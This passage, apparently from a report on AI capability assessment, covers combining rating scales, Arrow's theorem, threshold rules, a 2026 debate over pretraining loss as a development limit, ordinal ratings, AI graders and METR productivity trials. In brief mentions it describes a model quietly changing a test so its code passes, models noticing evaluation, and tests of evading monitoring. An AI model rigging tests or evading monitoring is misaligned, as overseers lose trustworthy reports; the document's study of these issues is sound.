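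Separate scales still let strengths offset weaknesses, because each level covers several skills. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to have "most aspects" of a level, so language models got level 3 for language despite their hallucinations and weak analytical reasoning. The chapter on constructing the framework instead says a rated AI can simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to its level, and by that standard language models would have stayed at level 2. The ratings also treated hallucination inconsistently, since it ruled out a higher level in problem solving but was tolerated in language.

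The nine ratings also don't describe any single system. Creativity is at level 3 because of systems such as AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program, while language models were typically at level 2. A company that took the profile as a description of a chatbot would overrate it.

Twenty-five researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. The limitations the OECD acknowledges after this review include overlapping abilities, missing tests for social interaction and creativity, and human baselines that differ between scales, since some compare AI with average people and others with experts. Level 3 on one scale may therefore not be as demanding as level 3 on another. This matters little if each scale has its own threshold, but it is a good reason not to add the levels up.

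### Three rankings that form a cycle

When an assessor knows only how the models rank on each scale, merging those rankings by majority can fail to produce an overall ranking, even with as few as three models and three scales.

| Scale | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Experiment design | B | C | A |
| Judgement about results | C | A | B |

Model A ranks above model B on coding and judgement, B ranks above C on coding and experiment design, and C ranks above A on experiment design and judgement. Each model therefore ranks below another on two of the three scales, so comparing them by a majority of scales gives no best model. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in majority voting in 1785.

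Averaging doesn't give a reliable ranking either, because the result depends on how the levels are numbered. If the best, middle and worst models on each scale are at levels 4, 3 and 2, then A, B and C all average 3. Renumbering the top level in coding from 4 to 5 puts A first, and doing the same on another scale puts B or C first instead, even though the order of the models on each scale stays the same.

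If three scales ranked three models at random, a cycle would occur in one case out of 18. Cycles should be rarer in practice, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but comparing more models makes them more likely.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't specific to majority rule. His theorem concerns voters, but it also holds for scales. Suppose a rule turns the orders of at least three models on two or more scales into one overall ranking, with ties allowed. Arrow's theorem states that the rule can't meet all of these conditions:

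- it gives a ranking for every possible combination of orders
- if one model is above another on every scale, it is also above it overall
- the overall order of two models depends only on their order on each scale, not on any third model
- no single scale decides every comparison by itself

The theorem covers only rules based on how models rank on each scale, so it doesn't rule out totals such as a weighted mean, which also uses the size of the gaps between scores. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using an interval scale for each ability isn't enough to avoid the theorem's result. The assessor must also be able to compare a unit on one scale with a unit on another. Dividing the scores on each scale by their standard deviation provides a way to compare units, but it violates the third condition because each model's score then depends on the other models.

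An assessor can also give up on a complete ranking and report that some models are not comparable. If all the scales reflect one ability, they will mostly rank the models in the same order, and the theorem matters little. It matters much more for formative indicators, which have no common cause to make their rankings agree.

### Outranking

Outranking methods compare models in pairs, and a large lead on one scale can't make up for a large deficit on another. The French mathematician Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In its basic form, one model outranks another if it is at least as good on scales whose combined weight reaches a set threshold, and if it isn't worse by more than a set amount on any scale.

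In the running example, the first model scores 0.80 on the tests and the panel rates it at level 2. The second model scores 0.60 and is rated at level 3. If the tests have a weight of 0.7 and the panel rating has a weight of 0.3, the first model is at least as good as the second on criteria that carry 70 percent of the weight. If the assessor requires 60 percent and sets the veto at a deficit of two panel levels, the first model outranks the second. If the panel had put the second model at level 4, the veto would apply and neither model would outrank the other.

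The weights here work like votes. They reflect how much each scale matters, but they don't set how many test points equal one panel level. The drawback is that the size of a lead no longer counts, so the result would be the same if the first model led by 0.61 to 0.60. Many versions therefore ignore very small leads. The veto also reintroduces some judgement about distances, because someone has to decide that two levels are too many.

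Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo (2009) adapted this approach to composite indexes of countries. For every pair of countries, they add up the weights of the scales that favour each one. They then score each possible ranking by adding up the weights that support its order for every pair, and choose the ranking with the highest score.

Suppose the scales in the cycle above have weights of 0.40 for coding, 0.35 for experiment design and 0.25 for judgement. The ranking A-B-C scores 1.80, the sum of the weights that favour A over B (0.65), B over C (0.75) and A over C (0.40). B-C-A comes second with 1.70, and none of the other four rankings scores more than 1.50. A therefore comes first, even though scales with 60 percent of the weight favour C over A. If the developer of B withdraws it, C moves ahead of A, which Arrow's third condition forbids. A computer also can't simply try every ranking when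 there are many models, since twenty models have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

### Lines, triggers and vetoes

A company that only has to accept or reject a model doesn't need to rank it against others. Suppose the company sets thresholds of 0.75 on the tests and level 3 on the panel's scale. It could require a model to meet both thresholds, or accept a model that meets either. It could also accept or reject models on their test results alone unless users report a serious problem. It would have to define a serious problem beforehand, for example as a majority of users having to redo the model's work.

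| Rule | First model (0.80, level 2) | Second model (0.60, level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | rejected because of the panel | rejected because of the tests |
| Either is enough | accepted because of the tests | accepted because of the panel |
| Tests decide, users can veto | accepted, unless the complaints meet the definition | rejected because of the tests |

The interview findings alone don't meet the company's definition of a serious problem, because they show only that the first model is less useful than its scores suggest.

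The rules carry different risks of error. Suppose each measurement puts a model on the wrong side of its threshold 10 percent of the time, and the errors are independent. The table gives the chance that the company accepts the model.

| Where the model really stands | Both must pass | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Above both lines | 81% | 99% |
| Above one line only | 9% | 91% |
| Below both lines | 1% | 19% |

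If the job needs both abilities, the company should require both and accept that it will turn away 19 percent of the good models. The "either is enough" rule suits a warning system, where crossing a line leads to extra precautions and a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. Both rules produce more errors as scales are added. With nine scales, a model that is really above every line would still fail at least one of them 61 percent of the time, and a warning system would raise a false alarm equally often. The OECD suggests a rule that requires passing every scale, level 5 on all nine, as a possible mark of human-level general intelligence.

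If the measurements tend to be wrong together, the second adds little protection.

A threshold of 0.75 also puts scores of 0.74 and 0.76 in different categories, even though they are almost the same. If the test index has a standard error of 0.03, a model with a true value of 0.80 scores above the threshold about 95 percent of the time, while a model with a true value of exactly 0.75 does so half the time. An assessor can reduce this problem by adding a middle zone in which the company gathers more evidence before it decides.

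### The dispute over pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about what a limit on AI development should measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 0.99, roughly that of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own code, corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent.

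Pachocki argues that new abilities have kept appearing as the loss fell, including some that nobody was testing for, while benchmarks lose their usefulness over time. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning, and the groundbreaking mathematical results began at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The proposed limits would be based on "perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity is another way of expressing loss) and would stay in place until developers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The rule pairs a numerical threshold with a condition that may well be qualitative. It is still only an outline, and Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) points out that a follow-up by OpenAI's leaders on November 30 specified no number, deadline or referee.

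Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, including scores on the AECI, a version of the ECI to which Anthropic adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models.

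| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. OpenAI had already acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining, so the two companies disagree only about how much this matters. The apparent speed of progress also depends on the measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the ECI has not sped up as much.

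The second drawback of a limit on loss is that developers could easily game it. They would gain by making a model look weaker than it is, whereas people usually worry about developers making models look better. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, gives Kaplan's examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, which can worsen the loss without harming the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing. To lower a model's ECI, by contrast, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the model's results.

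Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining showed misaligned behaviour less often, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan concedes, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

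Comparing different companies' models by loss is also difficult, because each company measures loss on its own data. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer. The newsletter thezvi reports a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and a measure of the finished model, such as the ECI. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

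How well a set of measures resists gaming depends on the rule that combines them. If development must pause only when a model crosses every threshold, a developer can avoid the pause by gaming only the easiest measure, which is loss. If crossing any one threshold is enough, gaming the loss doesn't help once the model's ECI is over its threshold. The second rule is much harder to game, but it would have stopped GPT-4.5 as well as o3.

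### Who does the weighing

Critics object that a profile leaves the hardest part, weighting the scales, to the reader. If experts won't say how much creativity matters compared with vision, people who know less will decide, or will just add up the levels. The OECD has itself moved toward using a total. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes a later paper that compares the nine ratings with what occupations require and calculates a total gap for each, which is smallest for office and administrative support.

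One argument for separate scales is that the right weights depend on the reader. A law firm has no use for AI that can manipulate objects and a warehouse has little use for creativity, so a single set of weights chosen by experts would suit neither. Readers also can't recover the separate scores from a total, though they could calculate a total themselves if given the scores. A government can use the OECD's total gap to see which occupations are closest to what AI can do, but not to see whether better language skills or better robot hands would close the gap for the others.

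Some comparisons need no weights, because one model is at least as good on every scale. But this becomes rare as scales are added. If the scales were unrelated, one of two models would lead on every scale half the time with two scales, but only once in 256 times with nine. It happens more often when the scales are related, though the models buyers struggle to choose between usually have different strengths.

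The objection is therefore partly right, and an assessor who knows which decision the profile will inform should publish thresholds for that decision along with the profile. Even thresholds aren't enough for a company that has to choose between the two hypothetical models, because each model passes one threshold and fails the other. The company still has to decide how much of its work is loosely specified.

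## Does a judgement keep its meaning when it is turned into a number?

The four approaches differ first on whether an assessor can treat a panel's level 2 as the number 2. An assessor who builds a mixed index has to, because the index requires arithmetic. Assessors who prefer interpretive bounds or separate scales avoid the conversion, partly because they doubt that the arithmetic means anything.

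### How renumbering the levels can reverse a ranking

Suppose a panel rates two pieces of work from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 5. Model A gets 2 and 5, and model B gets 3 and 3. An assessor could code the five levels as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. Both codings keep the levels in order, so they record the panel's opinion equally well.

| Codes for levels 1 to 5 | Mean for model A | Mean for model B |
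|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

A comparison of means is meaningful only if it gives the same result under every recoding that the scale permits. An ordinal scale permits any recoding that keeps the order. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, explain the problem using an ordinal mathematics test. Boys might do significantly better than girls on the original scores but not on the squared scores. There is no reason to prefer the original scores to their squares, so the finding depends on an arbitrary choice by the researcher.

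The difference between two means can be written as

mean of A − mean of B = Σ d_k × (share of A's ratings at level k or above − share of B's),

where d_k is the distance from level k − 1 to level k. In the example, this comes to 0.5 × (d_4 + d_5 − d_3). Model A therefore leads if the distance from level 3 to level 5 is greater than the distance from level 2 to level 3, and the panel's ratings contain no information about that.

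If A's share is at least as large as B's at every level, no term in the sum is negative, so no recoding can put B ahead. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance. It holds when the panel rates A at least as high as B on every piece of work, but it can also hold when B wins on some pieces. For example, if A is rated 3 and 5 on two pieces and B is rated 4 and 2, A's ratings dominate B's.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* that researchers should check for dominance before they compare means. In one of their invented examples, 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". With codes from 1 to 5, the students have the higher mean, 3.62 against 2.75. But 30 Marines and only 20 students answer "always", so dominance fails. By the formula above, the Marines would have the higher mean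 if the distance from "often" to "always" were more than 9.7 times each of the other distances. Requiring dominance rules out the comparison, but an assessor who finds such a large distance implausible could reasonably make it anyway and report how large the distance would have to be to reverse the result.

Reporting the share of work that reaches a threshold doesn't solve the problem when neither model dominates the other, because the ranking then depends on the threshold. Half of model A's work reaches level 4 and none of B's does, but all of B's work reaches level 3 and only half of A's does.

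### Michell and Lord

Michell's objection to coding applies whatever codes are chosen. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, says that measuring an attribute involves two tasks. The scientific task is to show that the attribute is a quantity, meaning that its degrees add up as lengths do, so that the difference between two lengths is itself a length. The instrumental task is to devise a procedure for finding the numbers. Michell thinks psychologists skip the scientific task, and blames Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things by a rule. Of 44 textbooks he found in one university library, 39 used a definition of that form. He calls the result "at best speculation", which seems to describe most panel ratings of AI as well.

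Michell allows the evidence that a capability is a quantity to be indirect, as it is for temperature and density. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory for testing whether something is a quantity using only rankings. Suppose the quality of a piece of work depends on which model does it and how complete the instructions are. Suppose also that model A does at least as well with half-complete instructions as B does with full ones, and that B does at least as well with sparse instructions as C does with half-complete ones. If the contributions of capability and completeness add together, A with sparse instructions must do at least as well as C with full ones. If panels repeatedly ranked the work otherwise, that would be evidence that the contributions don't add together.

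Optimists point out that temperature didn't start out as a measured quantity either. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* (2024), describes how researchers spent centuries relating temperature to other quantities, shielding their instruments from disturbances such as changes in air pressure, and checking predictions. Michell replies that this success doesn't show that everything that comes in degrees is a quantity. Larroulet Philippi concludes that Michell gives the optimists no good reason to give up, because they needn't accept his description of the attributes, but that they still have to make their case. The hope that ratings will one day become measurements gives little support to an AI index published today.

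The best-known defence of doing arithmetic with such numbers is a humorous story, Frederic Lord's *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A retired professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the first-year students complain that their 1,600 numbers are too low. A statistician calculates that their numbers have a mean of 50.3, while the whole stock has a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16. The gap is (4/16) × √1600 = 10 standard errors, and a gap that large has a probability of less than 1 percent in a random sample, whatever the distribution. When the professor protests that shirt numbers only identify players, the statistician answers that "the numbers don't know that", meaning that the calculation is the same whatever the numbers stand for.

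Edward Bennett's *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers* (1954) replied that the students were complaining about high and low numbers, which has nothing to do with identifying players. Zand Scholten and Borsboom develop this point. The numbers identify players on a nominal scale, but their mean also measures the machine's bias on an interval scale. The statistician's conclusion was about the machine, so it didn't break Stevens's rule. Lord himself wrote in 1954 that researchers should use methods based on order if they want their conclusion about an ordinal property not to depend on the codes.

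Later critics of Stevens make the more practical arguments that real data often don't fit his types of scale, and that the tests he forbids usually give the same answer as those he allows. They are right that a mean of ordinal codes can be informative. If a panel's mean rating of the same work falls from 3.4 to 2.9 over two years, the panel has probably become stricter. This conclusion is about the panel, just as the statistician's was about the machine. It doesn't follow that a 0.5-point gap between two models always represents the same difference in capability.

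### How often coded ratings mislead

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, examined articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the name for scales on which people rate their agreement. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the steps between ratings as equal. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, gives the number of articles as 68. Liddell and Kruschke showed that treating the steps as equal can produce differences that don't exist, miss real ones and reverse the order of two groups.

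Suppose the quality of AI work is continuous, and raters turn it into ratings from 1 to 5 with cut-offs at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. One model's work has an average quality of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's has an average of 4.3 with a standard deviation of 2. If quality is normally distributed, the first model gets a mean rating of 4.00 and the second gets 3.85, although the second does better work on average. This happens because the scale stops at 5, so work with a quality of 7 gets the same rating as work with a quality of 5. Averaging several ratings doesn't help, because they all have the same ceiling. The ceiling is likely to lower the mean ratings of strong but erratic AI models.

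The example assumes that quality is a quantity with a true average. If Michell is right and quality is only an order, there is no true average that the ratings could misstate.

Others reply that the errors are usually small. *The Assignment of Numbers to Rank Order Categories* (Labovitz, 1970) compared scoring systems that kept the same order, 18 of them randomly generated, and found that they correlated so closely that it hardly mattered which was the "true" one. But highly correlated scoring systems can still disagree about which of two models is better when the models' scores are close. If all five levels are equally common, the codes 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 have a correlation of 0.97 with the codes 1 to 5, yet they reversed the order of models A and B.

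The largest check comes from economics, in Kaiser and Lepinteur's *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025). Its experiments found that people use survey scales only slightly unevenly. It also re-estimated over 40,000 results from more than 80 papers without assuming that the steps on a scale are equal. The direction of an effect and its statistical significance mostly held up, but the size of one effect relative to another did not. An earlier version from July 2025, with over 30,000 results, found that significance held up less well, so only the finding about direction looks secure.

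If AI panels behave like survey respondents, a panel's mean is decent evidence about which of two models is better. A mixed index also requires knowing how many test points a panel level corresponds to, and the mean is poor evidence about that. AI panels are also much smaller than most economic surveys, so even their judgement of which model is better may be less reliable.

### Risk matrices

Risk matrices, which the EU's Code of Practice accepts for AI, combine ordinal ratings of likelihood and harm into a priority such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that organisations used matrices widely but little research had tested whether they improve decisions. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

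Matrices do worst when the more harmful events are the less likely ones. For example, a matrix might rate probability and harm as low or high, with the cutoff at 0.5, for a set of hazards whose probability is always 0.75 minus their harm. A hazard with a probability of 0.375 and a harm of 0.375 has an expected harm of 0.14. Both ratings are low, so it gets low priority. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and a harm of 0.15 has an expected harm of 0.09, but its high probability gives it medium priority. Every medium-priority hazard in this set has a lower expected harm than every low-priority one, so choosing at random would be better than following the matrix. AI misuse could well have this pattern, since the worst attacks tend to be the hardest to carry out.

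*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells another of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. Better design avoids some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions a matrix must meet to agree with the underlying quantities, including that a high-priority cell must never share an edge with a low-priority cell, because two hazards just on either side of that edge are almost equally serious. Many practitioners value matrices mainly for getting people to discuss risks, and Cox's calculations don't count against that use.

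### What readers make of "likely"

An assessor who turns an expert's "unlikely" into a probability needs to know what the expert meant by it. Juanchich (2020) cites findings that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance and others a 50 percent chance. In odds, those readings differ by a factor of 19, which is larger than the change in odds from any single piece of evidence in the month-long project example.

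The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability words on about 10,000 people in 24 countries, using sentences from its reports. People took both high and low probabilities to be closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27 percent interpreted the words as intended, and that this rose only to 40 percent when the corresponding numbers appeared beside the words. One of the researchers said that people's opinions affect how they interpret the words.

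Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors narrow a word's standard probability range where the evidence allows, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". Word choice can also affect trust. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* reports that some IPCC terms made people think scientists were divided, based on a 2025 survey of more than 4,000 UK residents.

These experiments tested members of the public reading climate reports, but experts who work together may agree more closely on what their words mean. Someone assessing AI capabilities can avoid the problem by asking each expert for a number during the interview, which is much easier than inferring one from a transcript afterwards.

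### Agreement between human and AI graders

AI developers increasingly have language models grade work against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Researchers usually check these AI graders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance.

AI graders often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, two experts judged which criteria AI answers met on 101 tasks. Kappa was 0.589 between the experts, and three AI graders' average kappas with the experts ranged from 0.535 to 0.605. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators labelled whether AI responses violated a rubric, and kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the AI grader.

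But human agreement isn't a high standard. If graders mark about half the criteria as met, a kappa of 0.589 means two experts disagree on roughly one criterion in five.

Agreement also falls when graders have more levels to choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared AI graders with people using macro F1, another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect. The AI graders scored 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was either met or not met, and 0.53 to 0.57 when partial credit was allowed. Chance explains some of the drop, because guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common levels and 0.33 with three. The drop is still a reason to doubt five-level scales unless the levels are described very clearly.

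A high agreement rate can overstate how well an AI grader matches experts, because some agreement happens by chance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts on 75.3 percent of overall preferences and Gemini-2.5-Pro on 73.9 percent. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.44 and 0.27, so more of Gemini's agreement would be expected by chance. The majority vote of three AI graders agreed with the experts 69.2 percent of the time, less often than the best single grader did. The AI graders were also stricter than the experts, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently.

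*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an AI grader tracked the average of 16 experts better than the experts tracked one another. That comparison favours the AI, because an average of 16 ratings contains much less noise than a single rating. If any two experts' ratings correlated at 0.3, the ratings of another equally good expert would correlate at about 0.51 with the average of the 16. Most scores in this study were also near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare.

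Correlations don't show whether a grader is too generous to one developer's models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), people gave work done with GPT models an average of 3.52 and work done with Claude models 3.40. The AI grader gave 3.85 and 3.56, widening the gap from 0.12 to 0.29. The human raters were volunteers from the researchers' own lab, so the exact figures may not generalise. Refusals can also distort a comparison. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), AI graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. If it refused the most harmful ones, its agreement figure leaves out the cases that matter most for safety.

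Repeating the grading doesn't reveal such errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small AI graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's. Even perfect agreement with people would show only that everyone applies the rubric in the same way, not that the steps between levels are equal, so the ranking of A and B could still reverse.

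### Reasons, conditions and surprises

Better spacing between the codes doesn't restore the reasons behind the panel's ratings. Suppose two raters both give the hypothetical model level 2, one because its responses never included questions about missing requirements and the other because nobody could maintain its code. An update that fixed one fault would leave the other.

Turning a judgement into a number also drops the conditions under which it holds. If a model deserves level 5 with complete instructions and level 1 without them, its average is 3, which describes its performance in neither situation. For a company that always writes complete instructions, the relevant rating is 5. An assessor can rate the two situations separately, but only after someone has noticed, usually through an interview, that the difference matters.

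A rubric also has no place for what its writers didn't expect. If a user reports that the model quietly changed a test so that its own code would pass, a grader may have to record this as one more fault under "reliability", although it could be the most important finding in the assessment. Anyone estimating a likelihood ratio also needs to know what the user reported, not only the score.

Scoring also takes time. Wolters Kluwer, an information company that serves risk managers, argues that the time people spend deciding whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent working out how accidents could happen and whether the controls would stop them. An assessor who still needs the scores can at least keep each one with the passage it came from.

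### How to test a coding

Assessors should check for dominance first because it takes almost no work. With few ratings, dominance can appear or disappear by chance, so Schnuerch and colleagues compare how well the data support four possibilities: no consistent order, dominance, the same shift at every threshold, and no difference. If there is no dominance, the assessor can calculate how unequal the steps would have to be to reverse the result.

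The assessor can also fit an ordinal model, such as the graded-response model, and see whether the conclusion changes. In a tutorial on these models, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) note that this is often the only way to find out whether assuming equal steps did any harm.

An assessor could test whether a coding leaves out too much by giving one group of managers the codes and another the full interviews, then asking both to predict which models will succeed in a trial. If the managers with the interviews predict clearly better, the coding has left out something important.

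The easiest way to justify the spacing between levels is to tie them to something that has a unit. Suppose a company records how long its engineers take to make each piece of AI work usable, and finds that level 2 takes 10 hours on average, level 3 takes 4, level 4 takes 3 and level 5 takes 2. Model A's two pieces, at levels 2 and 5, then need an average of 6 hours, and model B's, both at level 3, need 4, so B is better for this company. This comparison is in hours, so it doesn't require anyone to show that capability is a quantity. The company should still check that a level 3 piece takes about as long to fix whichever model produced it. If model A's level 3 work takes 7 hours and model B's takes 3, the panel's levels leave out something that affects how long the engineers need.

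## How accurate are human reports and judgements compared with measurements and fixed rules?

When an engineer says that AI cuts a ten-hour job to eight hours, the doubts about the spacing of panel levels don't apply, because the estimate is in hours. But the estimate may still be wrong, so an assessor needs to know how accurate such reports are, and then whether a person or a fixed rule should combine them with the test scores.

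### Developers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which METR compared developers' reports with recorded times. METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to open-source projects averaging more than a million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on the task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

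The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI available. The trial measured

S = (mean time with AI allowed) / (mean time without AI) − 1,

adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks. A value of −50 percent would mean that tasks took half as long with AI.

| Source | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
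| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, making them 1.25 times as fast, but their measured speed was 0.84 times their speed without it. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The gap between belief and measurement is more certain, because even a 2 percent slowdown is far from a 20 percent saving.

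The developers were good at judging other things. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the recorded times. The trial relied on self-reports for those times too, but the developers were reporting hours they had just worked. They went wrong when they compared those hours with the time the same work would have taken without AI, which they never saw.

Interviews and screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the rest. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and said it lacked unwritten knowledge of their projects. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which might be why it felt faster. The interviews couldn't have shown the size or even the direction of the effect, but they suggest where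 it applies. Becker and colleagues thought AI could still save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Why the trial became hard to repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the returning developers (interval from 38 percent shorter to 9 percent longer) and by 4 percent for the new ones (15 percent shorter to 9 percent longer).

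METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and in surveys, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. The lower pay of $50 an hour, down from $150, probably also discouraged people from joining.

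Withholding a few tasks from a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two. If the developer withholds those two, the measured saving is 5 percent, while the saving across all ten is 22 percent.

A reanalysis of the data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

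Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial "now unreliable". METR learned about most of these problems by talking to the participants. This qualitative evidence showed which way a controlled measurement was probably biased, but it couldn't provide a corrected figure.

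### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked respondents how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

The speedup from AI can differ from the increase in the value of the work, because people take on different tasks once AI makes them faster to do. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on the usual work without AI, and uses AI in the other four to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9. But if the website is worth only as much as eight hours of the usual work, the value of the week's work has risen by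 a factor of 44/40, or 1.1. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI research, though it is harder for people to estimate.

METR asked respondents how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to hire. It also asked about the fraction of value, in a question it designed to give roughly the reciprocal of the first answer. The answers to these three questions about value differed noticeably, so wording alone can change the result.

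Agreement between questions wouldn't prove much anyway, because self-reports can agree by sharing the same bias. In retrospect, the median survey respondent put the gain in value in March 2025 at a factor of 1.3. The developers in the first trial had expected a similar gain in speed (24 percent less time, or working 1.32 times as fast), but they were actually slower. The survey covered other people doing other work, so 1.3 could be right for them.

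METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, possibly too far.

Nobody knows whether developers using newer tools for different work overstate their speed as much as those in the trial, who did so by a factor of 1.25/0.84, or about 1.5. Correcting for the same factor would reduce the survey's threefold speedup to about 2. The survey's sample is also unusual, as only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part.

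METR recommends that companies surveying their own staff, as Anthropic does, ask about value and put the question to managers or productivity researchers. METR also wants to survey the same people again. The median respondent expects a gain of 2.5 in March 2027, so a later survey could compare that forecast with what people report then, though both figures would be self-reported.

### What trials leave out

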